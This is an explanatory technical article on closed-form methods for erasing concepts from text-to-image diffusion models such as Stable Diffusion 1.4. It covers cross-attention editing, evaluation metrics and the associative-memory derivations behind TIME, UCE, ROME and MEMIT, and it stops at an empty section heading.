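# Closed-form and cross-attention editing for removing concepts from image generators

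## How a prompt steers an image generator, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen style, person, object or theme. Closed-form editing is one family of techniques for this. An engineer specifies what a few of the model's weight matrices should output for certain words, solves an equation for the matrices that come closest, and replaces the originals with them. This requires no training run or example images, and the early methods finish in under a minute.

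The demand for such edits comes from the way developers build image generators. They train them on pictures and captions scraped from the web, and the finished models can imitate living artists, depict real people and produce sexual images. Filtering the data and training again is expensive: Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, a paper on removing up to 100 concepts at once, put the cost for Stable Diffusion at more than 150,000 hours of GPU time. Nor does it work especially well. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, counted 743 instances in what Stable Diffusion version 1.4 (SD 1.4) drew for 4,703 test prompts. For version 2.1, whose developers had trained it from scratch on filtered data, the count was still 586. (The tally takes in bellies and feet as well as genitals.)

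Researchers have tested most closed-form methods on SD 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. How those methods work and where they fall short depend on how the model turns a prompt into an image.

### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three components: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an autoencoder that converts images to and from a compressed form.

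A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, the units of text in the model's fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "a photo of the airplane", each of the five words is one token. The tokenizer adds a start token before them and an end token after them, then fills the remaining 70 places with padding to reach the maximum length of 77 tokens. In SD 1.4, the padding consists of more copies of the end token.

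These go into the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder outputs one vector of 768 numbers for each token, called its text embedding. Tokens exchange information inside the encoder, so an embedding reflects its context as well as its own token. For example, the vector for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" carries some information about the color blue. Lu and colleagues describe each embedding as enriched by the entire sequence, but CLIP's encoder uses a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones, so each embedding depends only on its own token and those before it.

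The start token's embedding is the same for every prompt because nothing comes before it. The end token and the padding come after all the words, so their embeddings can contain information about any of them. In the example, "airplane" is the sixth token, and each of the 71 embeddings after it may contain information about the airplane. An edit that deals only with the embedding of the word "airplane" leaves those 71 unchanged.

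The picture starts as random noise. SD 1.4 is a diffusion model, which means that it generates by removing noise step by step. During training, its developers compressed each image into a small array called a latent, added a random amount of noise $n$, and had a network predict that noise from three inputs: the noisy latent $z_t$, the timestep $t$ (which indicates how much noise there is) and the text embeddings $c$ of the caption. The network learned by minimising the average squared error of its prediction $\epsilon_\theta$:

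$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\| n - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, the software starts with a latent of pure noise, determined by a number called the seed. It then applies the denoising network repeatedly, 50 times by default, each time subtracting part of the noise the network predicts. The autoencoder's decoder turns the final latent into a 512-by-512-pixel image. The denoising network is called a U-Net because it shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and then expands it again.

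Left to itself this procedure follows the prompt rather loosely, and so SD 1.4 uses classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with the empty prompt (a start token and then nothing but end tokens). The sampler starts from the second and moves in the direction of the first, overshooting it:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right)$$

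With $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. The default in SD 1.4 is 7.5, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction.

Guidance uses the empty prompt in every image, so an edit that changes how the model processes that prompt's embeddings will affect every image. The empty prompt can also replace an unwanted concept. If the model responds to a prompt exactly as it responds to the empty prompt, the difference in brackets is zero and the prompt has no effect. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, used the empty prompt as the replacement for "nudity". Guidance also amplifies any response to the concept that remains after editing. If an edited model still responds slightly to "airplane", the sampler multiplies that response by 7.5 at each of the 50 steps.

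### The layers where text meets image

The U-Net reads the text embeddings in its cross-attention layers. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced the editing method TIME, chose these layers as the place to intervene, for a reason that the formulas make plain. Each layer has a key projection $W_k$ and a value projection $W_v$, two matrices that multiply the embedding $c_i$ of every token:

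$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

Meanwhile a third matrix turns the features of the half-formed image into queries, one for each position in the picture. Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ scores every image position against every token. The softmax converts each position's 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output $O$ gives each position the corresponding weighted average of the values. Suppose a wing is forming at some position. Its query will match the key of "airplane" better than the key of "the", so that position receives mostly the value vector of "airplane". Roughly speaking, the keys settle where in the picture a word has influence and the values settle what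 it contributes. (In practice each layer runs several such computations side by side, as so-called heads.)

The queries depend on the image and change with every step and seed, but the keys and values come only from the text. For a given prompt, the keys and values are therefore the same at every step, whatever the image looks like. This means one can compute the change needed to make "airplane" produce the keys and values of "sky" from the text embeddings, without generating an image or choosing a timestep.

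SD 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers and so 32 of these matrices. Orgad and colleagues report that the matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) still starts from the same arrangement, in which CLIP embeddings enter a U-Net through $W_k$ and $W_v$.

An edit confined to these matrices leaves the other 97.8% of the diffusion model unchanged, including all the layers that turn a value vector into a visible fuselage and wings. The edit changes what a word retrieves, but the model may well still be able to draw the object. Testing only with prompts that name the object cannot show whether it can.

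### What counts as erased

Most methods redirect a concept and do not blank it out. The concept to remove is the target concept, and the one that takes its place is the anchor concept: "art" for a painter's name, say. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general statement of the task that covers closed-form and other methods alike. Write $f_W(c)$ for the behaviour of a model with weights $W$ on concept $c$, and $D$ for some measure of difference. Erasing the target $c_t$ by redirecting it to the anchor $a$ means finding the change of weights

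$$\Delta^\star = \arg\min_{\Delta}\Big[ D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is small when the edited model treats the target as the original model treated the anchor. The second is small when the edited model treats all other concepts $C_r$ as before, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Nobody can list all other concepts, so an editor supplies a preserve set, a finite list of concepts whose outputs the edit should leave unchanged. *Empty SPACE* (2026) calls the anchor a destination or guide concept, and other papers call the preserve set a retain set.

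Three goals follow, which Orgad and colleagues took over from research on editing language models and Lu and colleagues adapted to erasure.

- **Efficacy:** a prompt that names the target no longer yields it. Lu and colleagues add that the result should still look natural and show something generic, or the broader category to which the target belongs.
- **Generality:** the target is also gone under other names. A model that has lost "airplane" should not draw one for "jet".
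- **Specificity:** prompts about anything else give what they gave before.

The last two conflict, because an edit that affects a concept's synonyms tends to affect neighbouring concepts too. In one test case from Orgad and colleagues, the edit makes dogs green. It should also make "a puppy" and "a bulldog" green but leave "a wolf" and "a hyena" unchanged, though the text encoder may place a wolf as close to a dog as some bulldogs. The problem is worse with personal names. Removing Bill Clinton may also affect images of Bill Murray, since the prompts share the token "Bill".

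The two main alternatives to closed-form editing are fine-tuning and output filtering. Fine-tuning can also remove concepts, but it adjusts the model's weights in many small steps of gradient descent, which takes longer and requires more care with settings. An output filter leaves the model unchanged and checks its finished images. For example, the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion replaces unsafe images with black ones, but anyone running the open code can switch it off.

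### Classifier accuracy and the harmonic mean

The most direct way to score an erasure is to generate a batch of images and use an image classifier to count how many still show the target. For everyday objects, researchers often use CLIP, which picks the class name that best fits the picture from a list, or ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Lu and colleagues used a celebrity detector from the company GIPHY for faces and the NudeNet detector for nudity. A good erasure gives low classifier accuracy on prompts for the target or its synonyms and high accuracy on prompts for other things. Kim and Qi call the share of images in which the classifier still finds the target the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a lower rate means a better erasure.

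Lu and colleagues combine the three goals into one figure. Their test on "airplane" shows how. They erased the class with UCE, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, and generated 200 images for "a photo of the airplane", 200 for each of three synonyms (aircraft, plane, jet) and 200 for each of nine other classes such as cats and trucks. CLIP recognised an airplane in 40.32% of the first group and in 49.83% of the synonym images, and the right object in 98.79% of the rest. To make high values good throughout, subtract the first two from 100%. That leaves 59.68% for efficacy, 50.17% for generality and 98.79% for specificity. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

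$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{0.5968} + \dfrac{1}{0.5017} + \dfrac{1}{0.9879}} = \frac{3}{1.676 + 1.993 + 1.012} \approx 0.6409$$

or 64.09%. An ordinary average would be 69.55%. The gap widens when one goal fails badly, which is the point of the formula. The unedited model, which erases nothing, would get an ordinary average of about 36% on this test simply for leaving everything else intact, and a harmonic mean of about 6%. The airplane, it should be said, is UCE's worst result among the ten classes, and its average over all of them is 85.48%.

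Accuracy after an edit means little without the accuracy before it. Unedited SD 1.4 produces a recognisable airplane for 95.08% of the synonym prompts, so the edit caused the fall to 49.83%. For "horse", the synonyms are equine, steed and mount, and the unedited model produces a recognisable horse only 45.74% of the time, so a low figure after erasure largely reflects the choice of words. Gandikota and colleagues report a similar case. Their edit reduced accuracy for cassette players to 0.0%, but the original model's accuracy was only 15.6%.

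The combined scores also differ between tasks. For celebrities, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of only efficacy and specificity, because people lack the clear synonyms that objects have. A model can therefore score high on celebrities even if a nickname still produces the erased face.

### CLIP score, FID and LPIPS

Styles and general image quality do not reduce to a class label, and for these the literature relies on other scores.

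The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. It is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, usually multiplied by 100. Erasing a concept should lower the score for that concept and leave it steady for all others. The useful range is narrow. Images from unedited Stable Diffusion score around 31 on captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Gandikota and colleagues found that the real photographs score slightly lower on their own captions, at 30.41, so a higher CLIP score doesn't prove that a picture is better. The measure is also somewhat circular, because one CLIP model supplies the text embeddings and another is often used to score the result.

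For 100 erased artists, Lu and colleagues subtract the CLIP score on prompts naming erased artists from the score on prompts naming retained ones. The result is a difference of a few points, which is not comparable to the harmonic means for objects.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images. A classifier called Inception converts each image into a vector of features. The formula then treats each collection as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and measures the distance between the clouds:

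$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the features of a trained vision network. Identical images score 0, and lower scores mean the images are more alike. Researchers generate each pair from the same prompt and seed, once with the original model and once with the edited one, so that any difference comes from the edit. LPIPS should be low for concepts that the edit is meant to preserve.

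Papers differ in which second collection of images they use to compute FID. Some use real photographs and others use images from the unedited model, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. Gandikota and colleagues report both kinds of score on COCO captions for models from which they had removed "nudity". Their comparison includes ESD, a fine-tuning method with two variants. ESD-x adjusts the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u adjusts the other layers.

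| Model | FID to real photographs | FID to unedited model's images | LPIPS from unedited model | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.49 | – | – | 31.32 |
| ESD-u | 14.16 | 3.73 | 0.23 | 30.45 |
| ESD-x | 14.45 | 2.33 | 0.18 | 30.81 |
| UCE | 14.84 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 31.26 |

The same UCE model scores 14.84 when compared with photographs and 1.82 when compared with the original model's output, so a reader who saw the two scores in separate papers might think one was very bad and the other very good. The ranking of the edited models also changes, with ESD-u first and UCE last against photographs, but UCE first against the original model's output. The second comparison is the relevant one for specificity, because the aim is to leave the model's behaviour as it was, and a model can drift away from its old behaviour while staying just as close to real photographs.

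Even among FID values against photographs, small differences between papers are not meaningful. For unedited SD 1.4, Lu and colleagues report 14.04 and Orgad and colleagues 12.67. A model can also have a good FID despite clear damage to neighbouring concepts. After the edits of Orgad and colleagues, the FID against photographs was 12.10, marginally better than before, but the share of correct images for neighbouring prompts (the wolves and hyenas) had dropped from 90.13% to 68.34%. FID can miss this damage because COCO captions describe everyday scenes of all kinds, and few of them involve concepts close to the edited one.

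## Weight matrices as associative memories

The algebra behind closed-form editing comes from research on memory in the early 1970s. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, each described a network that stores many pairs of patterns in one matrix and returns the second pattern of a pair when it receives the first. Anderson modelled groups of neurons in which each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. Kohonen studied the matrix as a way of storing data rather than as a model of the brain.

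The pattern that goes in is the memory key $k$, and the pattern that should come out is the memory value $v$. (These are not the attention keys and attention values of the cross-attention layers, although the words are the same.) To store a pair, one forms the outer product $v k^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a$ times $k_b$, and adds it to whatever the matrix already holds. After $n$ pairs the memory is

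$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

and multiplying it by one of the memory keys gives

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^\top k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

If the memory keys are orthonormal (each has length one and is perpendicular to the others), the matrix returns $v_j$ exactly, because $k_j^\top k_j$ is 1 and every other product is 0. If the keys overlap, the result also includes the other memory values, each in proportion to its key's overlap with $k_j$. Kohonen called this crosstalk.

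### An example with two memory keys

Suppose "airplane" has the memory key $(1, 0)$ and the memory value $(3, 1)$, while "cat" has the key $(0, 1)$ and the value $(1, 2)$. The sum of the two outer products is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

To make "airplane" return $(0, 5)$ instead, which might be the value for "sky", we subtract the old value from the new one to get $(-3, 4)$, then add the outer product of this difference and the airplane key to the matrix. This changes only the left column, so "airplane" gets a new value while "cat" still returns $(1, 2)$.

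Now suppose the two concepts resemble each other, and the key for "cat" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. This key still has length one, but its dot product with the airplane key is 0.6. The sum of outer products therefore returns $(3.6, 2.2)$ for "airplane" instead of $(3, 1)$, because it adds 0.6 times the value for "cat".

Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, showed how to avoid this by choosing the matrix differently. Write the memory keys as the columns of $K$ and the memory values as the columns of $V$, and look for the $W$ that minimises the total squared error $\|V - WK\|^2$. The solution is $W = V K^{+}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Recall is then perfect as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. In the example the result is

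$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

which returns both memory values exactly despite the overlap. There is a limit, however. Vectors of 768 numbers, the length of a text embedding in SD 1.4, allow at most 768 linearly independent keys. Beyond that number the formula gives the best compromise, and some error remains.

Such a matrix spreads each association across many entries. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns of 140 points using only 4,000 randomly placed connections, instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix, and it still reconstructed stored patterns from fragments, with some gaps. To remove "airplane", an editing method therefore has to compute a change to the whole matrix rather than delete a single entry.

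### Rewriting a rule in an image generator

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied this to trained GANs (generative adversarial networks), an earlier kind of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in one pass. They treated one convolutional layer as the memory. A key was the feature vector at a single location in the partly generated image, and its value was the small patch of features the layer produced there. The same key matches similar places in many images, so changing its value changes all of those places. In a model trained on photographs of churches, they replaced the tops of towers with treetops, and trees then grew out of towers in newly generated scenes.

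Their problem was to overwrite one pair in a matrix $W_0$ that already held many. They asked for the new matrix $W_1$ that minimises $\|V - W_1K\|^2$ for the old pairs, under the strict condition that $W_1 k_* = v_*$ for the new one. The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = K K^\top$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a vector that sets the size of the change, and $C$ is the sum of the outer products of all the memory keys, so it reflects which directions the layer's inputs usually take. Later papers call $C$ the key covariance, although they don't subtract the mean. The added matrix has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$.

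This vector determines the side effects. For any other memory key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$. In the example with overlapping keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ for "airplane" is $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to the cat key. The edit therefore leaves "cat" at exactly $(1, 2)$ while making "airplane" return $(0, 5)$. Adding the plain outer product, without $C^{-1}$, would have moved "cat" to $(-0.8, 4.4)$. With more keys than dimensions, the correction cannot keep every other output exactly unchanged.

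The layers of a GAN also contain nonlinear steps, so no formula gives $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and found $\Lambda$ by numerical optimisation. Restricting the update to one layer and one direction was important, because a search over all the weights tended to fit the few examples without producing a general rule. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later applied the same kind of rank-one update to image classifiers.

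### ROME: one fact in a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward module, or MLP, with two matrices. ROME treats the second matrix as the memory and edits it in one layer. For example, an edit could make the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris".

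1. To obtain the memory key $k_*$, ROME runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the input to the matrix at the last token of the name. This input varies with the words before it, so ROME averages over 50 random openings.
2. The memory value $v_*$ comes from gradient descent, which searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
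3. A formula then inserts the pair. Because the matrix is linear, $\Lambda$ now has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Nobody has a list of the memory keys from the model's training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

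"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on 7,500 false statements with GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. After an edit, the model preferred the new answer to the true one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but its score on the neighbours fell to 40.4%. ROME inserts only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it that a landmark in Paris is the Space Needle.

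### MEMIT: thousands of facts in one solution

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the strict condition with a sum of errors. Their method, MEMIT, puts the old pairs in the matrices $K_0$ and $M_0$ and the new ones in $K_1$ and $M_1$, and looks for the weights that fit both:

$$W_1 = \arg\min_{W}\Big(\|W K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|W K_1 - M_1\|^2\Big)$$

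The derivation takes a few lines. If the original weights $W_0$ are the least-squares fit to the old pairs, they satisfy $W_0K_0K_0^\top = M_0K_0^\top$. The new weights $W_0 + \Delta$ must satisfy the same kind of equation for old and new pairs together:

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = M_0K_0^\top + M_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $M_0$, and what remains gives the update:

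$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

$R$ contains the differences between the new memory values and what the matrix currently returns. $C_0$ stands for the old keys, again estimated from sample text, and $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old knowledge relative to the new.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME enforces the new association with an equality constraint and MEMIT with a least-squares penalty. For a single edit, the two updates point in the same direction but differ in length. ROME divides by $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$ and MEMIT by $1 + s$, so MEMIT moves the output only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its new value. In the two-key example with $C_0 = KK^\top$, $s$ is 1, so MEMIT would move the output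 for "airplane" only halfway, to $(1.5, 3)$, because the old pair for "airplane" is still among the pairs to be preserved.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It first uses gradient descent to find the hidden vector that layer 8 should output. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so MEMIT must recompute the memory keys at each step.

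Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 facts in GPT-J. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and specificity refers to unrelated facts:

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After ten thousand successive ROME edits, the model performed worse than it did with no edits. This is probably because the fixed $C$ does not specifically protect the facts already inserted, so each edit can disturb earlier ones. MEMIT instead solves for all the edits together.

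### What carries over to cross-attention

In an image generator, the matrices to edit are the cross-attention key and value projections, $W_k$ and $W_v$. For both matrices, the memory key is a text embedding. The memory value is an attention key for $W_k$ and an attention value for $W_v$.

The cross-attention projections multiply the text embedding directly, so there is no nonlinear step to work around. All 16 cross-attention layers also receive the same embeddings from the text encoder, which the edit does not change. An engineer can therefore solve for the 32 matrices independently, without the repeated measurements that MEMIT needs.

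The largest saving is in finding the memory value. ROME and MEMIT search for it by gradient descent, but in cross-attention one can run the anchor prompt through the original matrix and use the result. To turn "airplane" into "sky", the desired output is $v_* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of "sky". The preserved knowledge is also easier to specify. One can list the artists to preserve and compute their embeddings, whereas language-model editing had to rely on a sample of general text. Gandikota and colleagues built UCE around such a list and show that their formula reduces to MEMIT's update.

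Other parts of ROME transfer less well. ROME searches for a value until the whole model gives the desired answer, but a value taken from an anchor prompt is not checked this way. The anchor's attention keys and values produced the right picture in the original model, but they appeared there with the other embeddings of the anchor's own prompt. The layer's output is also an average over 77 tokens, so an exact fit for one of them does not determine the image. Finally, a concept still has no single memory key, because CLIP gives "airplane" a different embedding after different words, just as ROME's key depends on the preceding text.

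### Whether a good fit shows where a concept is stored

An edit can succeed even if the matrix never contained the concept. MEMIT's derivation assumes that training made $W_0$ the best fit to a set of pairs, but the assumption is unnecessary. If we define the old memory values as whatever the matrix returns now, $M_0 = W_0K_0$, the equation for $W_0$ holds automatically, so the same update would work on a matrix of random numbers. A small error in mapping "airplane" to "sky" shows that the matrix can accommodate the new pair, but not where the model stores its knowledge of airplanes.

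Researchers have directly tested the connection between storage and editing in language models. ROME uses causal tracing, which researchers later applied to image generators, to choose which layer to edit. The procedure runs the model on a prompt, then again with noise added to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the answer. In a third run, it restores the original internal state at one layer and token and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token. ROME edits also generalised best in those layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

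Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts, whereas the earlier comparison had used averages. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict, but the result was the same for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, for a second dataset and for GPT-2 XL.

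The study also covers erasure, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Tracing was hardly more useful there. Across all the tasks and editing methods, it explained at most 3.2% of additional variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. That conjecture fits this explanation better than the use of tracing to pick a layer. *Everything is Editable* (2024) similarly found that moving MEMIT's five-layer window up and down the model made little difference to the method's success.

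Later work has also raised doubts about what tracing locates. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found in a case study that tracing highlighted much the same region for an unrelated fact about the same subject, which suggests that tracing locates the subject rather than the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the same editing methods can alter grammatical behaviour, and calls the view of MLP weights as a store of facts "at best, an oversimplification".

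The evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that write text by gradually filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked in layers where tracing found little effect. These are again comparisons across layers, so they do not contradict the fact-by-fact result. Many editing methods still use tracing to select layers, including *Moir* (2026) and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

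Localisation methods are hard to test, partly because nobody knows where an ordinary model actually stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that comparing these methods with each other shows only whether they agree. Its testbed avoids the problem by fixing which parameters will hold a piece of knowledge before the model learns it.

The location of an edit may affect concept removal in a way that these success scores do not measure. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where a language model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. It hypothesizes that edits at the lookup stage are more robust, because an edit at the extraction stage leaves the fact in the model's internal state, where an adversary could find another way to extract it. Cross-attention edits raise a similar concern because they act on embeddings in which the text encoder has already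 represented the target concept.

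## Computing the edit by least squares

Finding new matrices that make a prompt produce the desired attention keys and values is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. In 2023, Orgad and colleagues solved it for one edit at a time with TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). Later that year, UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, extended the solution to many edits and a preserve set. The two formulas are nearly the same, but they limit changes to the rest of the matrix differently, which matters most for concepts that resemble the target.

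TIME was originally meant to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something unspecified, and erasure came later. Given "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion draws red ones. To make blue the default, the editor supplies that prompt as the target and "a pack of blue roses" as the anchor. TIME pairs each token in the target prompt with the same token in the anchor prompt, so "roses" is paired with "roses". "Blue" has no match in the target prompt, so TIME discards its embedding, but the anchor prompt's embedding of "roses" still contains information about the color.

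### Deriving TIME

Let $c_1, \dots, c_l$ be the text embeddings of the target prompt and $c_1^*, \dots, c_l^*$ their partners from the anchor prompt. Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for any one of the 32 key and value projections. The outputs we want are those the original matrix gives for the anchor, $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$. TIME looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$L(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \| W c_i - v_i^* \|_2^2 + \lambda\, \| W - W^{\text{old}} \|_F^2$$

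The sum is the erasure error, which measures how far the new output for each target embedding lies from the old output for its partner. The other term is a regulariser, which penalises changes to the matrix. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the penalty grows with the squared change in every weight. The editor chooses the positive number $\lambda$. Without the penalty, any matrix that fitted the few listed pairs would be a perfect solution, however much it changed the outputs for other words.

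To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to $W$. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ affects only the $a$-th number of the output, and it does so by multiplying the $b$-th number of $c_i$. The derivative of one squared error with respect to that entry is therefore $2\,(Wc_i - v_i^*)_a\,(c_i)_b$, and for the whole matrix it is $2\,(Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top$. The regulariser contributes $2\lambda(W - W^{\text{old}})$. Setting the total to zero and dividing by two gives

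$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} (W c_i - v_i^*)\, c_i^\top + \lambda (W - W^{\text{old}}) = 0$$

Now move everything that contains $W$ to the left:

$$W \left( \sum_{i=1}^{l} c_i c_i^\top + \lambda I \right) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i^* c_i^\top + \lambda W^{\text{old}}$$

and multiply by the inverse of the bracket:

$$W = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i^* c_i^\top + \lambda W^{\text{old}} \right) \left( \sum_{i=1}^{l} c_i c_i^\top + \lambda I \right)^{-1}$$

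The inverse always exists. For any nonzero vector $x$, multiplying the bracketed matrix by $x^\top$ on the left and $x$ on the right gives $\sum_i (c_i^\top x)^2 + \lambda \|x\|^2$, which is positive, so the matrix times $x$ cannot be zero. For the same reason, the objective has a single minimum, which the formula gives.

Orgad and colleagues report about 0.4 seconds for all 32 matrices on an NVIDIA RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card.

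### What the regulariser can do

A single target embedding $c$ with desired output $v^*$ shows what $\lambda$ controls. The solution then simplifies to

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \frac{(v^* - W^{\text{old}} c)\, c^\top}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}$$

For any other embedding $x$, the output moves in the direction $v^* - W^{\text{old}}c$ by an amount proportional to the dot product $c^\top x$. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks this movement by the same factor for every embedding. If a neighbouring concept, such as wolf, moves 0.6 times as far as the target, dog, it does so at every value of $\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ to protect the wolf also weakens the edit to the dog proportionally.

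With several target embeddings the relation is less tidy, but the measurements look much the same. Orgad and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight validation edits, scoring generality on related prompts and specificity on neighbouring ones:

| $\lambda$ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

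Multiplying $\lambda$ by a million halved generality and raised specificity by only nine points. With eight edits, differences of a point or two mean little. The scores barely change between 0.1 and 100, probably because $\lambda$ matters only relative to the squared lengths of the embeddings. Orgad and colleagues chose 0.1, which gave the best harmonic mean of the two scores. Below 0.01 the solution became numerically unstable, because the bracketed matrix is then so nearly singular that rounding errors dominate the result.

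The same tests support editing both $W_k$ and $W_v$. Changing only $W_v$ gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity at $\lambda = 0.1$, so also editing $W_k$ raises generality by eight points and lowers specificity by four. Orgad and colleagues also add to the sums three variants of each prompt pair, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". These variants raised generality from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered specificity from 67.8% to 65.4%.

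### TIME on 104 prompt pairs

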